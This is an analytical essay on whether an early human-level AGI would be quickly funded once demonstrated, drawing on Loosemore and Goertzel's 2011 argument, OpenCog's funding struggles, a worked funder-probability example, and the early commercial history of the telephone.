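# Would an early human-level AGI be neglected or quickly funded once its abilities were visible?

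## The 2011 argument that a working AGI would not be ignored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose intellectual abilities are roughly as broad and as strong as a human's. Definitions vary, and the differences matter here. Most writing on AGI is about whether people can build it, when, and how safe it would be. A narrower question is whether an early human-level AGI, once someone had built it and shown what it could do, would quickly attract money and experts or get little of either for years.

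In 2011 this was an open question. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes AI in that period as largely an academic problem that researchers pursued out of curiosity. AGI research received little funding even within the field. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), citing Stanford's annual report on AI, puts global private investment in AI at $5 billion in 2013 and $150 billion in 2024. Investors spent that money before any system was generally accepted as an AGI, which changes the question but doesn't quite settle whether an early AGI would be funded quickly.

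In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), AGI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argued that a working AGI would not be ignored. Their field was short of money at the time, and they discussed funding in only a few paragraphs of an essay on a broader topic. The essay went online in March 2011, and their chapter of the same title appeared in the Springer collection *Singularity Hypotheses* in 2012.

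### Sandberg's list

In an intelligence explosion, an AI system designs and builds a better AI system, which builds a better one still. AI abilities would then improve much faster than human researchers could improve them alone.

The idea is about half a century older than the essay. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby, and, for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He expected the machine to be expensive, because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, but thought it "cheap at the price". He did not say who would pay, though he pictured the first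 two machines in America and Russia and supposed they would agree to join into one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) was more urgent, and opened by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Loosemore and Goertzel were replying to a more recent text. In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg wrote to the Extropy email discussion list after a workshop on intelligence explosions. He was struck by how confident some participants were and by how much they disagreed. Some expected a process so fast that one system would take everything, while others expected it to be slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. Sandberg asked what would limit the speed and listed seven candidates: the economic growth rate, the availability of investment, the need to gather empirical information, software complexity,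 hardware requirements relative to available hardware, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

He asked which of these would limit an explosion first and how anyone could find out, without claiming that any of them would stop it. Loosemore and Goertzel turned the list into a series of objections and answered them in order, starting with growth and investment together. A machine that can design its successor still needs somebody to pay for laboratories, chips and electricity. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a later paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI and robots making more computer chips as one of the feedback loops that could drive an explosion. An explosion could therefore stall at the start simply because nobody funds the first AGI.

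### The argument in steps

Loosemore and Goertzel make this argument in two places. Under the label "Unrecognized Invention", they contrast AGI with the telephone and the phonograph, whose full potential, they say, people largely failed to recognise at first. Their later reply to the investment objection also brings in industry and the state.

1. People now communicate practically demonstrated advances widely and with enthusiasm, and such advances attract ample money and expertise.
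2. Several industries would profit from a human-level AGI at once. A system that understood its own design could improve other software as well. Finance, where programs already drove most US trading, usually takes up new software early, and military and intelligence agencies would find uses of their own.
3. States would compete. If a prototype came near the level at which an explosion looked possible, each government would want the finished system "before the other side does".
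4. AGI research gets little money now, but the reasons for that would not survive the existence of a capable system.
5. Low funding would therefore not last once such a system existed, and neither the growth rate nor the investment climate would hold an explosion back.

Loosemore and Goertzel only partly state the fourth step. They attribute the shortage to "a combination of reasons" but name only one, the premature claims of earlier AI researchers, which had made investors and funding agencies wary. A working machine would presumably ease that worry better than any argument could, but it would not obviously ease others, such as doubt about who would own the profits.

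The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which gets the least support. The premise is a generalisation about the present era, backed by no count of inventions and no modern case. It also covers only advances that somebody has practically demonstrated, a condition readers can easily miss. A demonstration here means showing witnesses, in public or in private, that a system can do something, rather than just claiming or planning it, and a machine can exist without one.

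Loosemore and Goertzel address part of that gap by dismissing what they call the "Bruce Wayne" scenario, named after the millionaire behind Batman, in which a lone inventor finishes an AGI in a garden shed and tells nobody. They argue that one person is unlikely to outpace whole teams working on similar projects, and that a team is unlikely to keep such a long and difficult project secret, given how much technical people talk to one another. This is plausible, but it does not cover a wealthy owner who prefers to keep the machine from outsiders, perhaps for fear that rivals would copy it or a government would take it over. Such a machine would be hidden from the market but not neglected, since its owner could keep paying for its development.

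The essay uses Japan to support its claim about growth rates. Japan's economy was "somewhat stagnant" in 2011, yet Loosemore and Goertzel had no doubt that a demonstration of powerful AGI would bring significant Japanese government and corporate funding. Their logic seems right, because a rich country with slow growth still has a great deal of capital, and what it spends on one promising thing depends more on the promise than on last year's growth. But the Japanese response was only a prediction, and later events fit it only in part. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) records that in April 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI, the largest that any private technology start-up had ever raised. Slow growth in Japan did not prevent that investment, but the money went to an American laboratory and towards an AGI that had not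 yet been built.

For its third premise, the essay takes Project Apollo as a model and suggests that entire national economies might turn to building the first superintelligent machine, as America turned to the Moon in the 1960s. This exaggerates Apollo, which was very expensive but left most of the American economy doing other things. The United States also committed itself to Apollo in 1961, before anyone had landed on the Moon or shown that it could be done, because the Soviet Union had put satellites and a man in orbit. Apollo is therefore an excellent example of rivalry increasing government spending, but hardly an example of money following a working invention. In the essay, governments react to a prototype that *approaches* the critical level, which leaves it similarly unclear whether the money would follow a working machine.

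Loosemore and Goertzel also warn that an intelligence explosion involves too many interacting factors for any firm conclusion, yet they end their reply on investment by saying "we can at least be sure" that growth and the investment climate would become irrelevant. The warning deserves more weight than the assurance, because their own discussion of hardware suggests that even prompt funding could fail to speed up progress much. If the first AGI needed a world-class supercomputer, they write, a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years.

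### Two claims that are easy to run together

Loosemore and Goertzel argue in the essay that a finished AGI, once demonstrated, would draw investment. They recognize that this differs from claiming that enough money would arrive beforehand for somebody to finish one. At the end of their reply, they call AGI investment "noticeably weak" and ask whether it might stay that way indefinitely, so that nobody builds a viable prototype and no investor comes to believe in one.

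They had written that a finished machine would "almost surely" receive significant investment, but they found it "hard to gauge" whether investment would come before then, and they described their own opinion as clearly biased. They thought a "permanent winter" was too unstable to believe in (an AI winter is a period in which funding for AI falls after promises have failed). They thought the funding climate was already improving, and even if it was not, they expected a surge of investment some day like the internet's in the late 1990s. They added that progress in neighbouring fields, from computer hardware to neuroscience, was steadily reducing the effort that an advanced AGI design would take, so the investment required would keep shrinking.

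The expectation of a boom has held up well. A $40 billion funding round is harder to reconcile with the expectation that costs would fall, although nobody knows the smallest sum that would have been enough, and a company may raise far more than the task needs because it wants to finish first.

Either claim could be true without the other. If investors refuse every speculative project but would rush to fund anything that plainly works, the essay is right about a finished AGI, but that may never matter, because nobody can afford to finish one. If investors instead pay enormous sums in advance based on partial results, the claim about a finished AGI is still true, but it explains much less, because whoever builds the AGI will have had the money all along. Events since 2011 look more like the second case.

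There are also many cases between a bare promise and a finished machine, where people have seen something impressive that falls short of AGI. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), by Levin and Maas, considers how outsiders could tell in such cases that AGI had come within reach of one massive engineering project. Levin and Maas observed that no AI laboratory had yet secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding; Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI was $1 billion over several years. They reasoned that if any group could make a convincing case that AGI was close, Silicon Valley would at least be investing far more heavily. The limited funding in 2020 therefore suggested that nobody had such a case.

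This is Loosemore and Goertzel's argument in reverse, with a convincing case in place of a working machine. Both arguments assume that investors reliably notice good evidence, in which case a lack of funding suggests that the evidence is weak. If investors often miss good evidence, we can't judge how near AGI is from a lack of funding, and a laboratory could be close to success while having little money.

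### Funding, adoption and the strict definition

The premise about industry also mixes funding with adoption. Funding here means the money and expert labour that people commit to developing an invention further after a demonstration, while adoption means that firms and people use it. Loosemore and Goertzel predict adoption when they say that AGI would soon become indispensable to finance. They link it to funding by supposing that money for practical applications would indirectly advance the core research. That is reasonable, but the effect can be slow, and funding can also come before adoption, as when investors spend for years on a product with few customers. The telephone and phonograph comparison similarly confuses leaving an invention undeveloped with misjudging its use. People can spend heavily on a machine without guessing its eventual main use. Neglect here means only that a working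 invention gets little money or expert effort for years after its demonstration.

Loosemore and Goertzel's argument also depends on what counts as the invention. It concerns a "self-understanding, human-level AGI", a system able to work in an AGI laboratory and improve its own design, and they date the start of the intelligence explosion from the day such a system starts work. They say a system could meet the bare minimum for AGI and be no more than a "general household factotum", but their argument does not cover a system that limited.

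This strictness makes the claim about a finished AGI much easier to defend. Anyone who owned a machine that could do the work of the best AI researchers could use it at once and would hardly need to persuade the public of anything, and it's difficult to imagine investors ignoring it. But the argument gives little guidance about a household helper, a system that is brilliant at some tasks and unreliable at others, or one whose abilities experts dispute, and an early AGI might well be any of these. The term has since come to be used more loosely. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* notes that writers often conflate AGI with "superintelligence" and "strong AI", and that some have claimed since 2023 that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, are already AGI. On that usage the claim has already been tested, but on Loosemore and Goertzel's it won't be until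 a machine can hold down a research job.

Early critics mostly did not challenge the premise that a working AGI would attract funding. The futurist Peter Bishop, whose comment accompanies Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter, doubted that an AGI must understand its own design, because humans do not understand theirs and a neural network might work without anyone being able to say how. He also questioned whether the first AGI would be a single machine and whether development would be explosive. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected in the thread *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that hardware design might run into computationally intractable problems, and that discovery depends on luck and real-world data as well as intelligence. Neither they nor Bishop questioned the funding premise, though Bishop had set out to examine the essay's assumptions and did not need computer science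 to question one about investors. His silence suggests that the premise looked obvious in 2012, but that is not a reason to think it true.

### How to test it on cases

Since the essay gives no worked cases, history has to supply them. The checklist for comparing them is this account's own and comes from none of the works above. It asks six things of each invention:

- Did the people who could pay see the ability, in public or in private?
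- Did they believe what they saw?
- Did they know of something useful to do with it?
- Could the owner expect to profit? An invention may be valuable to the world and a poor investment for the firm that holds it.
- Could anyone afford the next stage of development?
- Did the law, the government and the owner's own rules permit that development to go ahead?

A "no" to any of these could delay funding. Loosemore and Goertzel rely on modern communication for a "yes" to the first two. Their remarks on industry and finance bear on use and profit, and rivalry between states should help with cost, since a government can pay for things that no company would. They say almost nothing about permission.

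Each case will include the date of the demonstration, the date and size of the first large payment, who paid it, and what caused any delay. The dates matter because stories about visionaries and fools tend to shorten or lengthen the time between demonstration and funding. We also need to know who paid, because a state at war and a venture capitalist want different things.

The famous cases are a biased sample. We know about the telephone and the phonograph because they succeeded, so even the essay's two examples of poor recognition are inventions that somebody eventually picked up. An invention that worked but found no backer and disappeared leaves few records. Counting well-known inventions will therefore make neglect look rarer and shorter than it was. Cases can show how a delay came about and which of the six questions had the answer "no", but we can't use them to estimate the odds that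 a working invention goes unfunded.

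## AGI research short of money: the OpenCog project, 2009–2013

Ben Goertzel left unusually good records of the shortage of money at OpenCog, the open-source software project through which he hoped to build a human-level AGI. In October 2010, five months before he and Richard Loosemore wrote that AGI "receives relatively little funding", he published an itemised estimate of what the project needed. OpenCog's history shows how small the missing sums were and why people who could afford them held back. It can't test Goertzel and Loosemore's claim that a finished machine would draw money, because OpenCog never had a working AGI to show.

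### What Goertzel asked for and what he got

Goertzel had been refining his design, CogPrime, since about 1996, and had just finished a 900-page book about it with co-authors. By his own estimate, he and his colleagues had programmed perhaps 40% of it in OpenCog. He wanted to complete enough of the rest to make an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character that could respond sensibly to requests such as building something surprising out of blocks. He then planned to teach the toddler, study it and use it as a base for more capable systems.

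Goertzel wanted 33 people for this. Ten would program the AI, five would make the software run efficiently across many machines, five would work on robotics, five would work on a virtual world, and five would handle the computers, testing, management and documentation. The other three were Goertzel, his long-time colleague Cassio Pennachin and a business manager. At an average of $130,000 each per year, including overheads, the staff would cost about $4.3 million a year. Goertzel rounded this up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office, which came to $25 million over five years. He estimated that the same project would cost $35 million in Silicon Valley and about $13 million in a cheaper country such as Brazil or China, or $10 million if he also hired more people from outside the US.

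Hardware and office together took only about $700,000 a year of the American budget. Goertzel evidently thought he was short of programmers rather than computing power, which looks odd now that the leading AI companies spend so heavily on data centres and chips. He was less sure how long the toddler would take, and thought it might be three years or it might be seven or eight. But he expected progress within three to five years dramatic enough to keep funders paying.

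Goertzel got much less than the five-year plan called for. His CV (Goertzel, 2021) lists three Hong Kong innovation grants that paid seven programmers to work on OpenCog from 2010 to 2012, six in 2013–14 and seven from 2014 to 2016. That is roughly 34 programmer-years over six years, compared with 165 person-years in the plan. The true total was somewhat higher, because graduate students at Xiamen University in China and staff at Goertzel's consulting firm, Novamente, also worked on the software.

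The Hong Kong grants were also for specific applications: video-game characters, toy robots and virtual agents that would guide people's use of media. Novamente depended on contracts, and Goertzel complained that its customers' needs, more than those of AGI, had largely determined which 40% of the design got built. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) noted in *How long until human-level AI?* that AI research as a whole devoted only a fraction of its efforts to human-level AI, though this had been a core goal from the start.

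### The circular problem and the AGI Sputnik moment

Goertzel had spoken to a fair number of people rich enough to pay for the whole plan. Many of them respected the project, and he believed they would pay if they were confident enough that it would succeed, but he couldn't see how to convince them. A funder who asked an AI expert at the local university would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. One who read the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom many people considered a radical optimist, would find a predicted date of 2029 and might sensibly put the matter off until 2025. Few donors would read 900 pages, which offered a careful argument rather than a proof, and Goertzel's conference papers were too short to let anyone judge the design.

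Goertzel concluded that, barring luck, only an amazing demonstration would attract serious funding. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had made the world take spaceflight seriously in 1957, and an "AGI Sputnik" moment might do the same for AGI and bring money to many projects besides his own. But he needed serious funding to build such a demonstration, which he recognised as a chicken-and-egg problem. The only way out he suggested was to continue with the money he had and hope that the animated toddler would be impressive enough.

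The phrase spread to the forum LessWrong, where the encyclopedia entry *AGI Sputnik Moment* dates it, slightly too late, to a 2011 interview. The entry defines it as an impressive demonstration that convinces the public and private organisations that AGI is feasible. It adds that the comparison does not imply government funding, only that non-specialists come to believe that AGI is feasible. It also cites a warning from Goertzel and a co-author, Pitt, who expected progress after such a moment to be so rapid that any later attempt at regulation would be futile or dangerous. They therefore wanted more research on AGI safety beforehand.

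Sputnik is an awkward comparison for a poor project, because the Soviet state had already paid to develop the rocket as a missile before anyone saw a satellite. The LessWrong editors also call IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a Sputnik moment for "narrow" AI, meaning AI built for one kind of task. Deep Blue had a rich sponsor too, and 13 years after its victory AGI researchers were still looking for money.

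By 2013 Goertzel wanted to make the toddler a physical robot. *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence* (Goertzel 2013), a proposal to the foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, aimed for a humanoid robot that would score highly on the WPPSI, an IQ test for preschool children. The test includes answering questions in English, recognising visual patterns and handling blocks and puzzles. Goertzel sensibly ruled out engineering or teaching the robot specifically for the test. The proposal comes from a third-party copy of a released document, so it needs some caution. In his CV Goertzel lists a $100,000 grant for AGI research from the foundation in 2001, but none for this project.

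Keay (2013), in *To create a robot with common sense, mimic a toddler*, mentioned in late July that an Indiegogo crowdfunding campaign was running for a robot called Adam Z1. According to io9's *A project to build a robot*, the robot designer David Hanson, whose company launched the campaign, had brought in Goertzel, the roboticist Mark Tilden and Gino Yu, the Hong Kong professor who led the OpenCog grants. They promised that Adam Z1 would eventually speak, play with toys, draw pictures and respond with emotions. Like the rich donors, members of the public had to pay for the demonstration before they could see it.

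### Why funders held back

Loosemore and Goertzel blamed the premature claims of earlier AI researchers, without saying which. Two government programmes that began in the 1980s are likely candidates. One was Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which AGI researchers still cited in 2009 as a well-funded failure. The other was the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Levin and Maas write in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that DARPA spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993, in pursuit of what people would now call AGI. One year of that spending would have paid for Goertzel's five-year plan four times over. Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed the field had reached the "runway", their term for the stage at which a massively funded engineering project could reach AGI within a few years.

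In both cases governments funded a plan before anyone had a machine with the promised abilities. A funder could reasonably respond by distrusting plans but still trusting working machines, which would fit Loosemore and Goertzel's argument well. But a funder could also learn to distrust AI researchers in general, including their demonstrations.

Expert opinion gave funders another reason to wait. Goertzel's pessimistic university expert was not much of an exaggeration. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) cites a poll of academic AI researchers at a 2006 conference, most of whom did not work on AGI. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

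A funder who distrusted the experts could hardly check the design independently. Goertzel and Yu themselves described complex AGI designs as "partially implemented and inadequately tested" in *From here to AGI*. A partly built design is also hard to test, because it may do very little until the rest is built. As Goertzel put it, 40% of a brain doesn't give 40% of a brain's abilities. He may well have been right, but an unsound design would produce the same disappointing results at that stage.

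Some people who took AGI seriously preferred that it stay underfunded. One anonymous reader of Goertzel's budget was glad the project lacked the money, because nobody yet knew how to make a self-improving system safe. Goertzel replied that he had never seen a rigorous argument that the first attempt had to be exactly right. It is unclear whether such fears kept any donors away.

### What a demonstration is worth to a funder: an illustration

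An invented example shows why Goertzel put so much hope in a demonstration. All its numbers are made up except the $25 million budget and his time estimate.

Suppose a funder thinks a project has a 1% chance of being sound, meaning that $25 million would produce the promised result. If the project is unsound, the money is lost. To break even on average, the funder needs a sound project to pay off $25 million divided by 0.01, or $2.5 billion.

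Now suppose 90% of sound projects would produce a certain demonstration, and 5% of unsound ones would too, through luck, narrow engineering or careful staging. Out of 10,000 projects, 100 are sound and 90 of those give the demonstration, as do 495 of the 9,900 unsound ones. For a funder who sees the demonstration, the chance that the project is sound therefore rises from 1% to 90 in 585, or about 15%. The payoff needed to justify the $25 million falls to about $160 million.

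Past false claims can weaken this effect by making the funder doubt the whole field more or think that unsound projects often produce good demonstrations.

| What the funder believes | Chance before | Unsound projects that give the demonstration | Chance after | Payoff needed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 5% | 15% | $160 million |
| AGI projects are rarely sound | 0.1% | 5% | 1.8% | $1.4 billion |
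| Demonstrations often mislead | 1% | 30% | 3% | $850 million |

Doubt about the field reduces a funder's confidence more at first, but it's easier to overcome. A second, independent demonstration of the same quality would raise the 1.8% to about 24%, while the funder who distrusts demonstrations would only go from 3% to about 8%. Loosemore and Goertzel's argument therefore works best for a machine whose abilities are very hard to fake, such as one that does a research job for months, and less well for a charming robot in a stage demonstration.

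On the same numbers, Goertzel's circular problem was hard to escape. A careful funder might pay for the demonstration first and for the rest only if it succeeded. But Goertzel expected dramatic progress to take at least three of the five years, or $15 million. This funder would be certain to spend the $15 million and have about a 6% chance of spending the remaining $10 million, all for a 0.9% chance of success. To break even, the payoff would have to be about $1.7 billion, which is lower than $2.5 billion but still far above $160 million. Only a funder who arrives after someone else has paid for the demonstration gets the good odds, so every funder has a reason to wait.

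The calculation also assumes that the funder gets the payoff. Since OpenCog was open source, competitors could have used much of the result for free. A donor might not mind that, but an investor would, even after a demonstration.

### AGI researchers' own doubts about money

If more money would not have brought AGI much closer, low funding was reasonable and Goertzel's complaint is much weaker. AGI researchers had doubts about whether more money would help. At AGI-09, a conference in Washington in March 2009, Goertzel and colleagues surveyed 21 participants. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Six worked at independent AI research or information technology organisations, two worked at major corporations, and the other two were a non-profit administrator and a software patent attorney. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research.

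Survey participants estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by passing as human in conversation, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence. They also estimated how $100 billion a year for AGI research would change the dates. According to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, the median participant gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The hypothetical funding changed predictions by only a few years.

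Many participants thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, and that money could not speed these up. One said researchers would have to build new tools out of older ones, which would take time even in a crash programme. Others thought money could do harm by drawing scholars into fundraising and administration, or by making the field rich and so leading it to suppress dissent. Many also feared that funders would choose badly, and several recommended giving modest sums to a variety of groups instead of funding one huge project.

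Levin and Maas later generalized the first of these doubts. In their terms, a problem has a large "surface area" when researchers can divide it into well-defined parts and work on them simultaneously, so extra money speeds up progress. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a sequence of hard ideas, and hiring thousands of people achieves little. Most of the AGI-09 participants apparently thought AGI still had a small surface area.

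The survey's result on money is harder to interpret because of a misprint. AI Impacts reports that some participants were asked about $1 billion instead of $100 billion, and the published finding mixes both sets of answers. The error matters less because both sums were enormous for the field. At Goertzel's rate of $5 million a year per team, $1 billion would have paid for 200 teams for a year and $100 billion for 20,000. Participants could consistently believe that $100 billion would be mostly wasted and that $5 million a year for a good team would help a lot. Goertzel, who helped write the survey and then asked for $25 million, presumably believed something similar.

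Goertzel and colleagues argued that the doubts were probably sincere, since the participants stood to gain most from extra funding. This is only partly convincing, because a crash programme might have gone to one large institution and left most of them out, while modest sums for many groups would have suited a conference of small teams. AI Impacts notes that people at an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about when AGI will arrive, and 21 of them is a small sample. Even so, the participants gave specific reasons, and nothing suggests that they were concealing a belief that money would work.

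### Would the shortage have ended anyway?

Goertzel's circular problem could in principle keep the whole field underfunded indefinitely. Loosemore and Goertzel had dismissed such a "permanent winter" because they expected attitudes to soften, a boom to come eventually and costs to fall.

Some evidence suggested that attitudes were softening. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, Pei Wang described human-level AI as "less taboo (though still far from popular)" after several decades, and pointed to new books and meetings. The AGI conference series had started in 2008. But researchers can become more willing to discuss a goal long before anyone funds work on it.

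Goertzel had already been through the internet boom as chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company, from 1997 to 2001. He helped raise $21 million for it and managed more than 80 scientists and engineers, 45 of whom, by his account, were doing AGI research. His time there ended after the boom collapsed, and he was looking for funding again. Investors may well pay for AGI research during a boom, but they can also stop before it produces anything.

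The point about falling costs is the most persuasive in principle, because it doesn't require any funder to change its mind. If AGI kept getting cheaper to build, some group could eventually afford a demonstration out of its ordinary income. But five months earlier, when introducing his budget, Goertzel had said that his answer had hardly changed in five years and probably wouldn't change much in the next five. Most of his costs were salaries, and experienced programmers' pay doesn't fall when computers get cheaper.

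Loosemore and Goertzel's declared bias was real, since the end of the winter would have brought funding for their own work, but the boom did come. The AGI-09 participants, who had less obvious reason to be biased against funding, don't seem to have foreseen how much money their field would receive.

### What became of OpenCog

OpenCog's published roadmap once gave 2019–2021 as the dates for "Full-On Human Level AGI", but the project did not reach that goal. Goertzel stayed involved. He chaired a conference on OpenCog in 2020 and was still chairman of its foundation in 2021. But he also spent much of the decade on other work. He was chief scientist of a hedge fund from 2011 to 2015 and of Hanson Robotics from 2014 to 2019, and from 2017 he ran SingularityNET, a blockchain-based platform for AI services and AGI research.

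In 2010 he had already written that his team was moving "much more slowly and erratically" than it could have with proper funding, and the later grants partly support this explanation. The project had about a fifth of the planned labour, and that went largely to games and toys, so the plan for 33 people working on AGI full time was never fairly tested.

The rival explanation is that investors were right to doubt the design. Webmind had already raised nearly as much as Goertzel wanted in 2010, and he had used the money to prototype an early version of the same design. He valued that work partly because it taught him what not to do. Some of the money went into commercial products, such as a system for predicting markets from news, so Webmind was not a fair test of the design either. Still, investors had funded a large team for several years, and Goertzel had no demonstration from it that could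 persuade the next group.

In 2019, Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI, another AGI laboratory, which had no working AGI to show. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) noted that most AI research and development dealt with narrow AI but that some was dedicated to AGI. A complete lack of interest in AGI therefore can't explain why OpenCog stayed small for the whole decade. By the end of the decade, some investors were willing to fund unproven AGI work, but they chose different designs and teams.

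That still doesn't prove that the funders Goertzel approached were right about CogPrime. If his 2010 description of them is accurate, they relied on experts who would have said much the same about any AGI design, so they would probably have turned down a sound one too. His failure to produce a striking demonstration in some twenty years of work is stronger evidence against the design than their refusal, though for much of that time he had far less money than he thought the work needed.

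## The telephone and the phonograph: what happened after they were shown

The telephone and the phonograph each had paying audiences, newspaper coverage and a company behind it within a year and a half of its first demonstration, although Loosemore and Goertzel cite both as examples of poor recognition, without giving dates or sums. The telephone soon became a large business, but hardly anyone worked on the phonograph for most of the next decade.

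### How the telephone got started

Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of deaf pupils in Boston, had backers before he invented the telephone. In February 1875 the lawyer Gardiner Hubbard and Thomas Sanders signed an agreement with him to promote his work on the telegraph. But Hubbard, whose daughter Bell hoped to marry, warned him to "abandon your foolish telephone", according to Wondermark's *True Stuff*, an article on the telephone's early history.

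Bell received his patent on 7 March 1876, three days before he transmitted his first complete sentence. In June he showed the telephone to the judges of the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia, who gave him a medal. In October he and his assistant, Thomas Watson, held a two-way conversation over two miles of telegraph wire between Boston and Cambridgeport. Sceptics had said that a telephone could never be as accurate as a telegraph, so each man wrote down what he said and heard, and a Boston newspaper printed the two records side by side.

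Bell then demonstrated the telephone in public. According to IEEE's *Alexander Graham Bell*, 500 people in Salem heard Watson speak from Boston, 18 miles away, in February 1877. A lecture in Providence drew 2,000. Bell was short of money, and the ticket sales helped support him. But in May, about 700 people in Lawrence paid to hear Watson and heard almost nothing because the line was bad.

That same month Hubbard advertised pairs of telephones for lease, at $20 a year for social use and $40 for business. He founded the Bell Telephone Company in July. Its first 5,000 shares all went to seven people: Bell, his wife, three other members of the Hubbard family, Sanders and Watson. The company had leased 3,000 telephones by the end of the year, but it still had no large outside investor.

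### What Western Union turned down

The telephone's reputation as a neglected invention comes largely from a story about Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company. In a 1913 talk, Watson said that the company's president had refused, "somewhat contemptuously", to buy all of Bell's patents for $100,000. The Telecommunications History Group puts that at nearly $3 million in 2024 dollars. IEEE dates the refusal to September 1876, and American Heritage's *William Orton* dates it to late 1876.

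Documents from the time support the story only in part. Hochfelder (2002) explains in *Constructing an Industrial Divide* that Hubbard's letters suggest he negotiated with Western Union from October 1876 to December 1877. But the copies that the company's president, William Orton, and his successor, Norvin Green, kept of their own letters don't mention any such talks before February 1878. Hubbard probably made an offer and Western Union probably refused it, but the price comes from Watson's memory more than 35 years later. His claim that within two years Western Union would gladly have paid $25 million is even harder to check.

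The most famous quotation in the story, which calls the plan to put telephones in every city "idiotic on the face of it", is spurious. It supposedly comes from a report by a Western Union committee, but Wondermark, drawing on research by Phil Lapsley, found no trace of the text in anything written up to 1950. It seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, in an engineering journal. Richard Levine, the engineer who published it, later said he had combined two similar versions, one of them well known among engineers around Boston. Chauncey Depew, often named as the Western Union president who received the report, was a railway lawyer and never ran the company. IEEE still presents the line as part of a genuine report of 1876.

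Orton's remark that the telephone was a toy has better support, though all of it is second-hand. It appears in an 1884 book by George Prescott, and Depew told a version of it in the 1920s. By Depew's account, Hubbard offered him a sixth of the invention for $10,000, and he asked Orton for advice. Orton told him the device was only a toy. If it did have any value, Orton said, Western Union owned an earlier patent by the inventor Elisha Gray and would take the business from Bell. Depew was still tempted, so Orton went to his house that night and talked him out of it.

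Some of this account must be wrong, because Gray had filed only a provisional notice in 1876 and Wondermark dates Western Union's purchase of his rights to 1877. But if the account is even roughly true, Orton was telling an investor that the telephone was worthless while planning to compete for it. He may have wanted to save a friend's money. Either way, his remark is poor evidence of what Western Union believed, and the company's purchases are a better guide.

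Western Union also had decent reasons to refuse. Its main business was short commercial messages, and it could send up to four at once on a single wire. A telephone conversation took up the whole wire and worked only over a short distance. According to Wondermark, Orton also hated Hubbard, who had campaigned for a government telegraph service. Hochfelder doubts this, because Hubbard's papers show that the two men were friendly and that Orton once took Hubbard home to dinner.

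Hubbard himself had doubts about what he was selling. In January 1878 he wrote that he doubted anyone could make a valuable instrument under Bell's 1876 patents, and that the valuable features were in the 1877 patents. If Orton refused in the autumn of 1876, he was refusing an early design that Hubbard later thought little of. Hubbard was too pessimistic, since the courts later upheld the 1876 patent, but nobody could have known that at the time. Wolff (1976), in *Innovation*, similarly described the refusal as a missed chance but not a ridiculous one.

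### Was the telephone neglected?

Western Union soon began paying for telephones of its own. Under Orton it had already spent about $1 million on telegraph and telephone patents. It now acquired the rights to designs by Gray and another inventor, Amos Dolbear, and employed Thomas Edison to improve on Bell's telephone. In December 1877, 21 months after Bell spoke the first sentence over a telephone, it set up a telephone company.

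Edison's transmitter was louder than Bell's, and Bell's agents began to demand one as good. Watson worked nights on the problem until the company bought a design from another inventor, Francis Blake. Competition therefore drew expert labour as well as money into the telephone.

Bell's company sued for patent infringement in 1878. In *The Holding of the Business*, a chapter of his 1910 history of the telephone, Herbert Casson counted 600 lawsuits over eleven years. The dispute with Western Union ended on 10 November 1879, when Western Union accepted Bell's patents and agreed to leave the telephone business, and Bell's company agreed to stay out of the telegraph business.

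Casson describes this as the surrender of a giant whose lawyer had told it that it would lose. Hochfelder points out that the same lawyer also said Western Union had strong patents of its own. The company was also worried about the financier Jay Gould, who was building a rival telegraph network in 1879 and whose managers were in contact with Bell's about an alliance. Western Union apparently gave up the telephone partly to protect its telegraph business. That decision turned out badly in the long run, but the company made it after investing in telephones for two years.

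Telephone use grew quickly from a very low base. The first commercial exchange opened in New Haven in January 1878 with 21 telephones. According to Time, the company had one paying subscriber in Manhattan in 1877, and the 1878 directory listed 252 names. Chicago Public Library's *Telephones, 1877-1892* gives 455 subscribers in Chicago in 1878 and 2,971 telephones there in 1880. By the end of 1880 the United States had 47,900 Bell telephones, about 16 times as many as three years earlier. The company's first annual report gave a much higher figure, 133,692, perhaps because the company counted transmitters and receivers separately.

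After the settlement, the owners reorganised the business as the American Bell Company and in 1880 raised its total capital to $5 million. That figure overstates the investment in development, because it was capital on paper rather than cash spent on better telephones. But the company also made a profit of more than $200,000 that year and paid its first dividend on 1 January 1881.

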